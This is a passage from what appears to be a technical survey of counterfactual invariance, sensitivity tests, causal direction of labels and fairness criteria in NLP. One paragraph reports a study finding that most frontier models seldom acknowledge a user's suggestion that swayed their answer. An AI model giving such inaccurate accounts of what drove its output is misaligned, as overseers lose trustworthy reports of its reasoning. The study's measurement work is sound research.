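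All four predictors label the original review correctly. The invariance test alone would not separate the correct predictor from the constant one, and the sensitivity test alone would not separate it from the mixed one.

Passing both tests is still weak evidence, because they cover only two edits. A rule that predicts positive whenever the word "tasty" appears would pass both, yet it would classify "Not tasty at all" as positive. The choice of edit also matters, because the cue-only predictor would pass this invariance test if it favoured Indian food as well as Mexican.

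*ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying the cipher that encrypted a file, tests a heuristic that is close to the constant predictor and uses only the file's size. The heuristic never changed its answer when the testers flipped bytes or added short runs of zeros, but always did when they manipulated the size. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was much more accurate, but a ranking by invariance alone would put it below the heuristic, because 76.1% of its answers changed when the testers put 16 zero bytes at the front of the file.

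### Two kinds of edit

Feder and colleagues write both tests in causal notation. An invariance test uses X(z′), whereas a sensitivity test uses X(Y = y′), the text as it would have been with another label and every other cause unchanged. In the hospital example, this is the note the same hospital would have written if the patient had not had the condition. It would have the same header as the original note, so a classifier that used only the header would give both notes the same diagnosis and get one wrong.

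CheckList, the toolkit by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes "directional expectation tests", which apply an edit with a known effect. One test adds "You are lame." and similar phrases to tweets about airlines and counts a failure if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's service failed on 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's on 0.8%. A constant predictor would pass this test, since its score never rises.

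Other directional tests require a particular new label. In one task, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Replacing a person's name in both questions should leave the model's answer unchanged, but replacing it in only one should make the model answer that the meanings differ. Both models tested failed more often when the name changed in only one question. BERT failed 35.1% of these tests, compared with 11.8% when the name changed in both, and RoBERTa failed 30.1%, compared with 9.4%.

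Contrast sets are a more thorough form of sensitivity test. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to existing test items. These edits usually changed the label but left the rest of the item alone, including any cues that a model might use as shortcuts. For example, one item asks whether a sentence about two chow dogs is true of a pair of photographs, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Their main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. On pairs with opposite labels, a model that always predicts the same label has 50% accuracy and zero consistency.

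They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. On the task with photographs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was only 30.1%. Human accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, human scores fell by 6.8 points.

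One of the lowest scores was for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it was biased toward one word or the other, and that what followed "with" almost never changed its choice. They also note that contrast sets can reveal such failures but cannot show that a model has none, because nobody can write and label every possible edit.

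### Results for newer models

More recent models still fail both kinds of test, but at very different rates. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited 50 programming problems and gave them to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then ran the models' code against the tests for the original problems. When the edits only deleted words, the code still passed 85% of the time on average.

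Other edits reversed a key word, for example from "max" to "min". This changes the correct program, so code that still passes the original tests has not followed the edit. The models' code still passed in 46% of cases. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as adaptation, but this is generous because code can also fail the original tests by being wrong, and the models failed roughly 8% to 15% of the problems before the edits. When a neutral word replaced the function's descriptive name, the pass rate on the original tests after a reversal fell from 46% to 34%. Apparently, the descriptive name had prompted some models to reproduce a familiar solution.

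*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models stay consistent when a logic question is reworded. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent across the reformulations for only 86.6% of questions, and GPT-5.4-mini for only 60.3%. The older o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was consistent for 96.9%. Most models were affected least by rewording that put a sentence into the passive voice.

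Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied both tests to language models that act as safety judges. Such a judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and decides whether the agent's behaviour was safe. Rewording the policy should not change the verdict, whereas making it more lenient should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the first test and fail the second. Because a model's answers can vary between identical runs, they subtracted this background rate from the rate at which rewording changed verdicts:

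excess flip rate = P(verdict changes after rewording) − P(verdict changes on an identical rerun)

Weng and colleagues tested four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning produced an excess flip rate of up to 9.1%. They describe the two reactions as comparable in strength, but these figures suggest that changing the policy's meaning had a much larger effect. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after rewording than on an identical rerun.

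Some newer benchmarks test both invariance and sensitivity. *DecisionPivot* (2026) scores models on whole groups of contrasting items as well as on single answers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes edits that make a maths problem unanswerable, so a model should refuse or point out the fault. All four models it tested did worse on edited problems, though the stronger ones handled rewording well.

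### Excessive invariance

Research on image classifiers has mostly focused on failures of invariance. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to change the classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure, in which the classifier's answer stays the same even though the true class has changed.

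To find such cases, they built a classifier that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards from its output to an image. The output has two parts: the numbers that determine the class, and all the other numbers. They combined the class numbers from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The classifier's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of a standard network, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

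Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the same loss function that encourages shortcuts, because it rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence.

Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training against ordinary adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The usual defence requires the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original, but pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while some larger changes leave the digit the same. A small ε does not cover those larger changes, and an ε large enough to cover them also covers the 5, which the classifier then has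 to call a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, the classifier was certain to keep its correct answer if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits by hand within this limit, and in 88% of cases people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images, and on 60% of images altered by an algorithm.

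Counterfactual invariance avoids this trade-off if Z has no effect on the label. The edits then never change the label, so a predictor can pass both tests, as the correct one did in the restaurant example. But if Z affects the label, requiring invariance to Z is like choosing an ε that is too large.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to decide which features a model should be invariant to. Let Xᵢ be a feature, such as the word in one position, and X₋ᵢ the rest of the text. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label that the text would have if the feature were xᵢ. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

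PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from a text that lacks the feature and has another label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label y:

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y)

For example, "The soup was not good" is negative. Replacing "not" with "very" or "really" makes it positive, but replacing it with "never" does not. If nine in ten of the words that fit in its place make the sentence positive, the PN of "not" is 0.9. To find its PS in the same context, we start from "The soup was very good" and replace "very" with "not". The sentence becomes negative, so PS is 1. PS is lower in other contexts, such as "I loved this soup and will not share it", which is positive even with "not" in it.

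Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each feature and label. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They admit that this makes nearly every feature in language somewhat spurious, since context can usually change a word's effect, so in practice they treat features with low PS as spurious. These fall into two groups, which need different tests:

| Kind of feature | PN | PS | Example | Suitable test |
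|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | low | low | the director's name in a film review | replace the name and expect the same prediction |
| Necessary but insufficient | high | low | "not" in natural language inference | keep "not", change the rest so that the label changes, and expect a new prediction |

The concern with "not" is that a model may rely on the word alone, so the test has to keep the word and vary its context. The new context adds other words, and the model may fail because of those words instead. Two test sets for word overlap, built in different ways, gave very different estimates of how much the same model relied on overlap.

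PN and PS do not answer Eisenstein's question of why negation seems more suspect than "delicious". In his toy grammar, both "was not" and "delicious" have a PN of 1, because replacing either always flips the sentiment. Both also have a PS of 1. The only positive wording without "was not" is "was delicious", and negating it makes the sentiment negative. The only negative wording without "delicious" is "was greasy", and changing "greasy" to "delicious" makes the sentiment positive. But neither feature determines the sentiment by itself, so a high PS does not mean that a model could safely use the feature alone.

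An analyst who has a list of the features that matter can test a model for both sensitivity to those features and invariance to the rest. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that infers emotions from facial muscle movements, using a causal graph that lists the movements that matter for each emotion. The sensitivity score is the share of cases in which removing a listed movement shifts the prediction in the expected direction. The invariance score is the share in which removing an unlisted movement leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.

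The scores are reliable only if the list is accurate. Huynh and colleagues trained the model to satisfy both the invariance and sensitivity requirements, then compared the movements it used with those present in each face. Agreement was 0.24 with a graph learned from data, no better than in a control, and rose to 0.59 with a verified graph.

### Influence measured by removal

A similar test can show whether a piece of information influenced a language model's answer. Suppose that a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. They classify the suggestion as follows:

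- **Influential:** the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, and at most once in the four runs without it.
- **Non-influential:** the model does not give the suggested answer, or gives it in at least three of the four runs without the suggestion.
- **Unscored:** the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, and in exactly two of the four runs without it.

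This is close to PN, with the model's answer in place of the true label. Whether the answer is correct plays no part.

Zhou and colleagues used this test to check whether eleven frontier models report such influence accurately. Each model had to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on. Nine models named the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had no influence. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

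A model could do well on one kind of case by always crediting the suggestion, or on the other by never crediting it. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds, gives both strategies a score of 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on this measure. Fine-tuning on labels from the removal test raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86 on a separate test set. A version trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there, but its final answers stayed at 0.50.

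### Dependence and internal routes

These tests show whether the output depends on something in the input, but not how the network uses it. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a suggestion may reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, and the removal test then counts the suggestion as non-influential. Redundant cues can also hide an effect. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a condition if a note contains either hospital A's header or its usual abbreviations. If a note contains both, removing the header doesn't change the diagnosis, although the classifier would use the header if the abbreviations were missing.

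A change in the output does not show how the network used the changed word. If changing "Mexican" to "Indian" lowers a review's score, the network may treat the cuisine as direct evidence, or the cuisine may affect how it interprets "tasty". Two networks could differ in this way and still give the same output for every possible text, so no test of outputs could distinguish them.

Researchers can run a network on both the original and the edited text and observe both outcomes, which they cannot do with most systems studied in causal inference. They can also copy the value of an internal unit from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. Feder and colleagues describe such units as mediators, meaning variables through which the input affects the output. *Fragile Reasoning* first identifies maths problems that a model gets wrong after a harmless change, such as "$5" to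 "5 dollars", and then examines the model's internals to find where the error arises.

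## Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

The tests described so far compare two versions of a text. Often only one version exists, so an analyst has to look for signs of invariance in ordinary data. Which signs to expect depends on how people produced the data. Readers who vote on whether a review is helpful respond to its text, so the text causes the label. If the label is a star rating and the reviewer writes to explain it, the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues draw a separate causal graph for each case.

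### Three parts of a text

In principle, an analyst could give every property of a review its own place in the graph, including its topic, tone and writing quality. Veitch and colleagues avoid this enormous task by dividing the text into three parts according to their causal links with Y and Z. The division looks like this for two tasks:

| Part of the text | Helpful votes (Y) and sentiment (Z) | Star rating (Y) and film genre (Z) |
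|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by Z | whether the review covers sizing, which affects the votes | "I loved it", which depends on the rating |
| Irrelevant to Y | exclamation marks that readers ignore, which depend on the sentiment | "haunted house", which depends on the genre |
| Tied to both (the shared part) | the amount of detail, which depends on the sentiment and affects the votes | a mention of Adam Sandler, which depends on both genre and rating |

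The parts of the text can be correlated. Wang and Veitch (2022) point out in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the unaffected part may influence the rest. For example, a reviewer who covers sizing may write a longer review.

### Helpful votes

The causal graph has arrows from the sentiment to the irrelevant and shared parts of the text, and from the shared and unaffected parts to the votes. A dashed line between sentiment and votes represents any association that does not go through the text.

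Sentiment does affect the votes along one path, which goes through the shared part. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

The dashed line can represent confounding. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, books tend to get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Product type is therefore a common cause of a review's sentiment and its helpfulness votes.

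It can also represent selection. Suppose a shop has 400 reviews, 100 for each combination of positive or negative sentiment and helpful or unhelpful votes. If the shop deletes the 100 reviews that are both negative and unhelpful, all the remaining negative reviews are helpful, compared with half of the positive ones.

Unlike this kind of confounding, selection can associate Z even with the part of the text that Z does not affect. For example, if readers prefer reviews that cover sizing, the negative reviews that remain after selection will cover it more often than the positive ones, even though sentiment does not affect whether reviewers mention it. This association changes the independences that an invariant predictor must satisfy.

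Whichever path produces the association, exclamation marks can help predict the votes, much as the hospital's header helped predict the diagnosis.

### Star ratings

In the anticausal graph, arrows run from the rating to the unaffected and shared parts of the text, and from the genre to the irrelevant and shared parts. A dashed line again joins Y and Z. As in the hospital example, changing Z cannot change Y.

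The shared part is now a collider, so genre and rating become associated once a classifier conditions on the text, as in the earlier Adam Sandler example.

Confounding arises if, for instance, fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do. Selection occurs in the earlier example, where the dataset covers only films with at least 100 reviews.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) adds a third mechanism, in which the label causes Z and Z then affects the text. For example, a website might print a banner above every five-star review. The rating causes the banner, but the banner doesn't reliably predict the rating because another website may not use one.

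They imitated each mechanism in a task that predicts a film's genre from a plot description, then reversed the resulting association between cue and label in the test data. With standard training, a classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 15% when the label had produced the cue, from 79% to 21% under selection, and from 74% to 62% under confounding. The cues differed in kind and strength, so these figures do not show which mechanism is most harmful in general.

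### Purely spurious associations

Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | (the part of X unaffected by Z), Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know Z and the unaffected part, the rest of the text tells us nothing more about the label. Knowing Z removes the association along the dashed line, so any remaining information must come from the shared part.

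The helpful-votes example fails this test because, among reviews with the same sentiment and coverage of sizing, the more detailed ones still get more votes. The example would pass if sentiment affected only things that readers ignore, such as exclamation marks.

The film example also fails. In an extreme version, suppose that reviews mention Sandler exactly when the film is a good comedy. Take 100 reviews, 25 for each combination of good or bad film and comedy or other genre:

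| | Good film | Bad film |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 25 reviews, all mention Sandler | 25 reviews, none do |
| Other genre | 25 reviews, none do | 25 reviews, none do |

Genre and quality are unrelated here, but once we know a film is a comedy, the mention tells us whether it is good. If the mention were the only information in the text, a classifier that used it would be right 75% of the time. A classifier invariant to genre would have to ignore the mention and would be right only 50% of the time. Veitch and colleagues use the same logical structure to show that invariance can discard useful information.

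The film example would pass if genre affected only words such as "haunted house" and critics used those words equally often in reviews of good and bad horror films. The experiment that attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and other common words passes exactly. Removing the suffixes recovers the original review, which Z did not affect, so the original review and Z together determine the whole text.

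Outside such experiments, nobody observes the unaffected part directly, so an analyst has to argue that an association is purely spurious. To call Z itself spurious, Wang and Veitch also set the stricter condition that Z must not cause Y. Sentiment would not qualify in the helpful-votes example, because enthusiasm leads to detail, which leads to votes.

### Deciding the direction for a dataset

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, decide the direction from the way people collected the data. Whichever of the text and the label came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the second in response to the first. For a new dataset, an analyst can ask:

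1. Who produced the text, and did they already have the label in mind?
2. Who produced the label?
3. Which of the two came first?
4. What did the person who produced the second one see?

The task is anticausal if the writer worked from the label and causal if the labeller worked from the text. A useful check is to imagine changing the text or the label before the other exists. If the shop had shown its readers a different review, their votes might have changed, but altering the vote count afterwards would not change the review.

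The causal direction can differ between datasets for the same kind of task. In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators saw a passage and wrote questions about it, so Jin and colleagues treat predicting the answer from the question as anticausal. In Natural Questions, annotators answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, so the same prediction is causal. Recognising a writer's intent is anticausal if the writer stated the intent before writing, and causal if other people inferred it from the text.

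Sometimes neither the input nor the label causes the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the example of predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray of the same patient. Both depend on the tumour, and the laboratory does not use the X-ray to produce its result. An input can also contain both causes and effects of the label, as Wang and Veitch note of medical tests that a model uses to predict a disease.

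### Disagreements about direction

Eisenstein calls the distinction "somewhat vexed". He thinks the direction is clear in tasks such as summarisation and translation, but that many others fit either description. The label can be seen as a cause of the text if the writer had it in mind, or as an effect if we care more about the annotator, who has to read the text whatever the writer intended. In his toy grammar, Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of its sentiment, while Jin and colleagues list review sentiment as anticausal, meaning that the label causes the text.

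Part of this disagreement is about which label Y refers to. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of producing a review and its rating. The reviewer may choose a rating and then justify it, or describe the experience and then choose a rating, or someone else may read the review and guess the rating. Only the first makes the task anticausal. An analyst can rule out the third by checking where the ratings came from, but there is usually no record of whether a reviewer formed an opinion before or after writing the text.

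Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer from reviews whether the text or the rating came first. They scored the sentiment of every sentence. They assumed that the text came first if the star rating was closer to the average score of all the sentences, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the average score of the most intense sentence and the last one. This rule classified 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of a set of app reviews as rating-first.

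These shares are weak evidence about individual reviewers. The rule comes from psychological research on how people remember experiences, and nobody asked the reviewers what they had done. It also puts every review in one of two groups, so it would produce some split even if it could not detect the order.

Researchers also classify similar tasks differently. Grunenwald and colleagues treat predicting a news article's topic as causal because the article's content determines its category, but they treat predicting a film's genre as anticausal because the genre shapes the plot description. Veitch and colleagues treat product category as anticausal for a similar reason. The same reasoning could apply to news, since a journalist who sets out to write a sports story has chosen the topic before writing the text.

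Jin and colleagues present evidence that the causal direction affects how much unlabelled data helps. In a causal task, where the text causes the label, unlabelled texts show how people write but should reveal little about how readers will judge them. In an anticausal task, the label shaped the text, so patterns among unlabelled texts may help to recover it. Across published studies, adding unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04% in 55 causal cases and 1.70% in 50 anticausal ones.

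Individual results varied widely, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of studies may have biased the comparison. They also compressed six translation datasets, expecting a shorter description in the causal direction, and this held for five of them. Such traces of causal direction are too unreliable to replace a record of who wrote what. Jin and colleagues recommend that data collectors record the direction, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats this advice.

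### The two stages of MNLI

MNLI's writers composed each hypothesis to fit a given label, so Veitch and colleagues treat the task as anticausal. The label influenced only the hypothesis, because the premise came from an existing source.

The roughly 393,000 training pairs have only the label the writer was assigned. For the 40,000 development and test pairs, the official label is the majority vote of the writer and four readers. That label is partly a cause of the hypothesis, because the writer was instructed to write to an assigned label, and partly an effect of it, because the readers voted after reading it.

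Williams and colleagues report that the official label matched the writer's in 92.6% of these pairs and differed in 5.6%, while the remaining 1.8% had no majority. So treating the whole dataset as anticausal is a reasonable approximation. The task would be causal if the same readers had labelled sentences that other people wrote for an unrelated purpose.

The causal direction also affects what it means to remove negation from a hypothesis. Veitch and colleagues take Z to be whether the writer intended to use negation. In the anticausal graph, changing Z leaves the label fixed, so X(z) is what the writer would have written for the same label without a negation word. In the earlier example, a writer who needed to contradict "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" could have written "The differential will stay the same" instead of "The differential will not grow". Deleting "not"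 doesn't produce X(z), because it changes the label.

In MNLI, the label prompted writers to use negation. This fits the mechanism that Grunenwald and colleagues add, in which the label produces Z, better than it fits confounding or selection.

### A common cause missing from both graphs

Veitch and colleagues name one main limitation of their graphs, which is the assumption that no further common cause links Z to the part of the text that Z does not affect. Their own example of books casts doubt on this assumption, because the type of product affects both how positive a review is and what it discusses. Reviews of shoes discuss sizing, for example, and reviews of books do not. If books get more positive reviews than shoes, discussing sizing will be associated with negative sentiment, even though sentiment does not affect whether a review discusses sizing.

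A method that requires predictions to be independent of sentiment would then discourage the model from using sizing, even though sizing is legitimate evidence of helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues call their procedure overly conservative in such cases because it discards more information than invariance requires.

If the dataset records the type of product, an analyst can compare shoe reviews only with other shoe reviews. Fawkes and Evans derive the independences for more general graphs of this kind. Their result holds only if the analyst has measured enough variables to block every non-causal path between Z and the prediction.

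## The independences an invariant predictor must satisfy, and what they fail to prove

An analyst who has only one version of each text can still rule out some predictors. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect, so if that part is independent of Z in the data, the predictions must be too. Veitch and colleagues apply d-separation to their two graphs to find when this independence holds. Each result is an independence signature, a statistical independence between predictions and Z that every invariant predictor must satisfy under that graph.

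### Three cases

In the film reviews, the star rating is Y and the genre is Z. The only arrow at the unaffected part of the text ("I loved it") comes from the rating, so every path from there to the genre runs through the rating:

- **Confounding:** "I loved it" ← rating ← reviewer's tastes → genre
- **Selection:** "I loved it" ← rating → inclusion in the dataset ← genre
- **Shared part:** "I loved it" ← rating → mention of Sandler ← genre

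The rating is the middle of a chain or a fork on each of the three paths, so conditioning on it blocks them all. An invariant classifier's predictions are therefore independent of genre among films with the same rating, which is written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The same reasoning applies if the label causes Z, as in MNLI, where the label prompted writers to use negation. Among true contradictions, an invariant classifier predicts "contradiction" equally often with and without a negation word. Across the whole dataset, it may still predict "contradiction" more often when there is a negation word, because a larger share of those pairs are contradictions.

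For helpful votes, the text comes first and the arrows point the other way. If sentiment and votes are confounded, the paths from the coverage of sizing to sentiment are:

- coverage of sizing → votes ← common cause → sentiment
- coverage of sizing → votes ← amount of detail ← sentiment

The votes are a collider on both paths, so the paths are blocked as long as we don't condition on the votes. An invariant predictor's output is then unconditionally independent of sentiment, or f(X) ⊥ Z. Conditioning on the votes would open both paths. Among helpful reviews, for example, those that don't cover sizing are more likely to have another quality that makes them helpful, such as the detail that comes with enthusiasm.

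Selection changes the result. Suppose a shop has 200 positive and 200 negative reviews. Each group contains 100 helpful reviews, of which 80 cover sizing, and 100 unhelpful ones, of which 20 do. The shop then deletes four in five of the unhelpful negative reviews, regardless of what they cover. Of the 120 negative reviews left, 84 cover sizing, or 70%, compared with 50% of the positive ones. A classifier that predicts "helpful" whenever a review covers sizing is invariant to sentiment, yet it now predicts "helpful" more often for negative reviews. The difference disappears among reviews with the same label, because 80% of the helpful reviews and 20% of the unhelpful ones cover sizing whatever their sentiment.

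Conditioning on the votes works here because it blocks the path coverage of sizing → votes → inclusion ← sentiment. If the amount of detail affected the votes, conditioning on them would also open the path through detail. Veitch and colleagues therefore assume in this case that the association is purely spurious, which removes that path.

| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | Further assumption | Signature |
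|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | confounding, selection or both | none | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Causal | confounding only | none | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | selection only | purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

All three cases also assume that Z shares no further common cause with the unaffected part of the text. The theorem gives no independence condition for a causal task with both confounding and selection.

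### Why one predictor can rarely satisfy both

Suppose there are two groups of 100 reviews, with 70 positive reviews in the first and 30 in the second. A classifier labels 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones as positive in both groups, so its predictions are independent of the group given the label. It predicts "positive" for 63 + 3 = 66 reviews in the first group and 27 + 7 = 34 in the second, so its predictions are not independent of the group without conditioning on the label.

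When the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions is

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in the groups' shares of positive labels)

which is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 here. The gap is zero only if the groups have the same share of positive labels, or if the classifier is as likely to call a negative review positive as a positive one, which makes it useless. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 40 points. To close it, a classifier would have to make at least 40 errors in the 200 reviews, for instance by predicting "positive" for exactly half of each group.

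An analyst who gets the causal direction wrong may therefore reject a good predictor. The analyst may also train with a penalty that enforces the wrong signature. Veitch and colleagues warn that such a penalty may fail to encourage invariance, or may discard more information than invariance requires.

### Fairness criteria

In fairness research, Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, and these conditions have other names. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, or f(X) ⊥ Z. Equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, or f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The classifier with rates of 90% and 10% satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

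*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute, Z, had been different, which corresponds to counterfactual invariance. In one example, an insurer predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively or have more accidents, so a price based on colour alone would overcharge them. In a linear model, a predictor that uses both race and colour can subtract the effect of race, leaving only the information that colour carries about aggressive driving. A predictor may therefore need Z as an input to be invariant to Z.

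Veitch and colleagues' theorem shows that counterfactual fairness implies either demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure. They suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as fundamental and use the causal graph to choose between the other two criteria, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and argue that in certain settings the criteria are equivalent. They add a third criterion, calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, each group has the same share of positive labels (Y ⊥ Z | f(X)). Their three settings are:

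- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits one. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the label.** Both having a disease and having money make people more likely to get the laboratory tests that put them in the dataset. The equivalent criterion is equalized odds.
- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has records only of its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their protected attribute. The equivalent criterion is calibration.

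They tested this on income data with a simulated protected attribute, introducing each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor averaged a model's predictions for each person under both values of the attribute. These are the remaining differences between the groups, where 0 means that the predictor meets the criterion:

| Bias introduced | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
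| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the criterion that matches the bias is close to zero. This confirms that an invariant predictor shows the expected signature when the experimenters know how the bias arose. It does not test the converse, that a predictor with the right signature is invariant. To derive the converse, Anthis and Veitch assume that the association is purely spurious and that the data are faithful to the graph, meaning that every independence in the data follows from d-separation rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

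Real datasets may not fit any of these settings. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the link to demographic parity requires the protected attribute to be as good as randomly assigned within the dataset. For law school applicants, this would mean that the men who applied would all still have applied had they been born female, with grades like those of the women who did. This is hard to believe if society discourages women from a career in law. Suppose birth sex is as good as random in the general population. The paper proves that all counterfactually fair predictors then satisfy demographic parity exactly when birth sex is also as good as random among the people selected.

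Data can sometimes refute this assumption. Women are under-represented in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from the US census. If sex were as good as random within the dataset, no woman's chance of inclusion could exceed about 48%, whatever her other characteristics. But the dataset includes everyone who meets fixed rules on hours and earnings, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model of the usual kind, with independent noise, can give the right counterfactuals for sex in this dataset. They add that a dataset can pass this check and still violate the assumption.

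An independence test may also fail because of an effect that the analyst considers acceptable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for the University of California's admissions figures, so a test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. But the association between sex and admission disappears within departments, as Fawkes and colleagues recount, because women applied to more competitive ones. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form forbids every effect of sex, including through the choice of department.

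### Adjustment sets

Two graphs cannot cover every dataset. Fawkes and Evans extend the signatures to any graph that has a valid adjustment set, meaning a set S of variables such that comparing cases with the same S gives the causal effect of Z on the prediction:

P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σₛ P(f(X) = y | S = s, Z = z) P(S = s)

Let S be a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path in the graph between Z and the prediction, and that includes nothing affected by a variable through which Z acts on the prediction. If f is invariant, then f(X) ⊥ Z | S for every such S.

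The proof compares two groups of reviews with the same S, one positive and one negative. Because S is a valid adjustment set, the negative group's predictions have the same distribution as the predictions the positive group would have received if its sentiment had been negative. Invariance means that this change in sentiment would not have changed the positive group's predictions. The two groups' predictions must therefore have the same distribution.

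In the earlier example of books and shoes, S can be product type, the common cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 book reviews and 40 of 100 shoe reviews are positive, and that half of the positive shoe reviews, half of the negative ones, and no book reviews mention sizing. Sizing then appears in 20 of the 120 positive reviews (17%) and 30 of the 80 negative ones (38%). The classifier that uses only sizing is invariant to sentiment, but it would fail a test of outright independence. It passes a test of independence conditional on S, since it predicts "helpful" for half of the shoe reviews and none of the book reviews, whether the reviews are positive or negative.

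Veitch and colleagues' signatures follow as special cases, because the label is a valid adjustment set in the anticausal graph and the empty set is a valid one in the causal graph with confounding. Fawkes and Evans's proof also drops the requirement that Z be discrete.

### The same data with and without invariance

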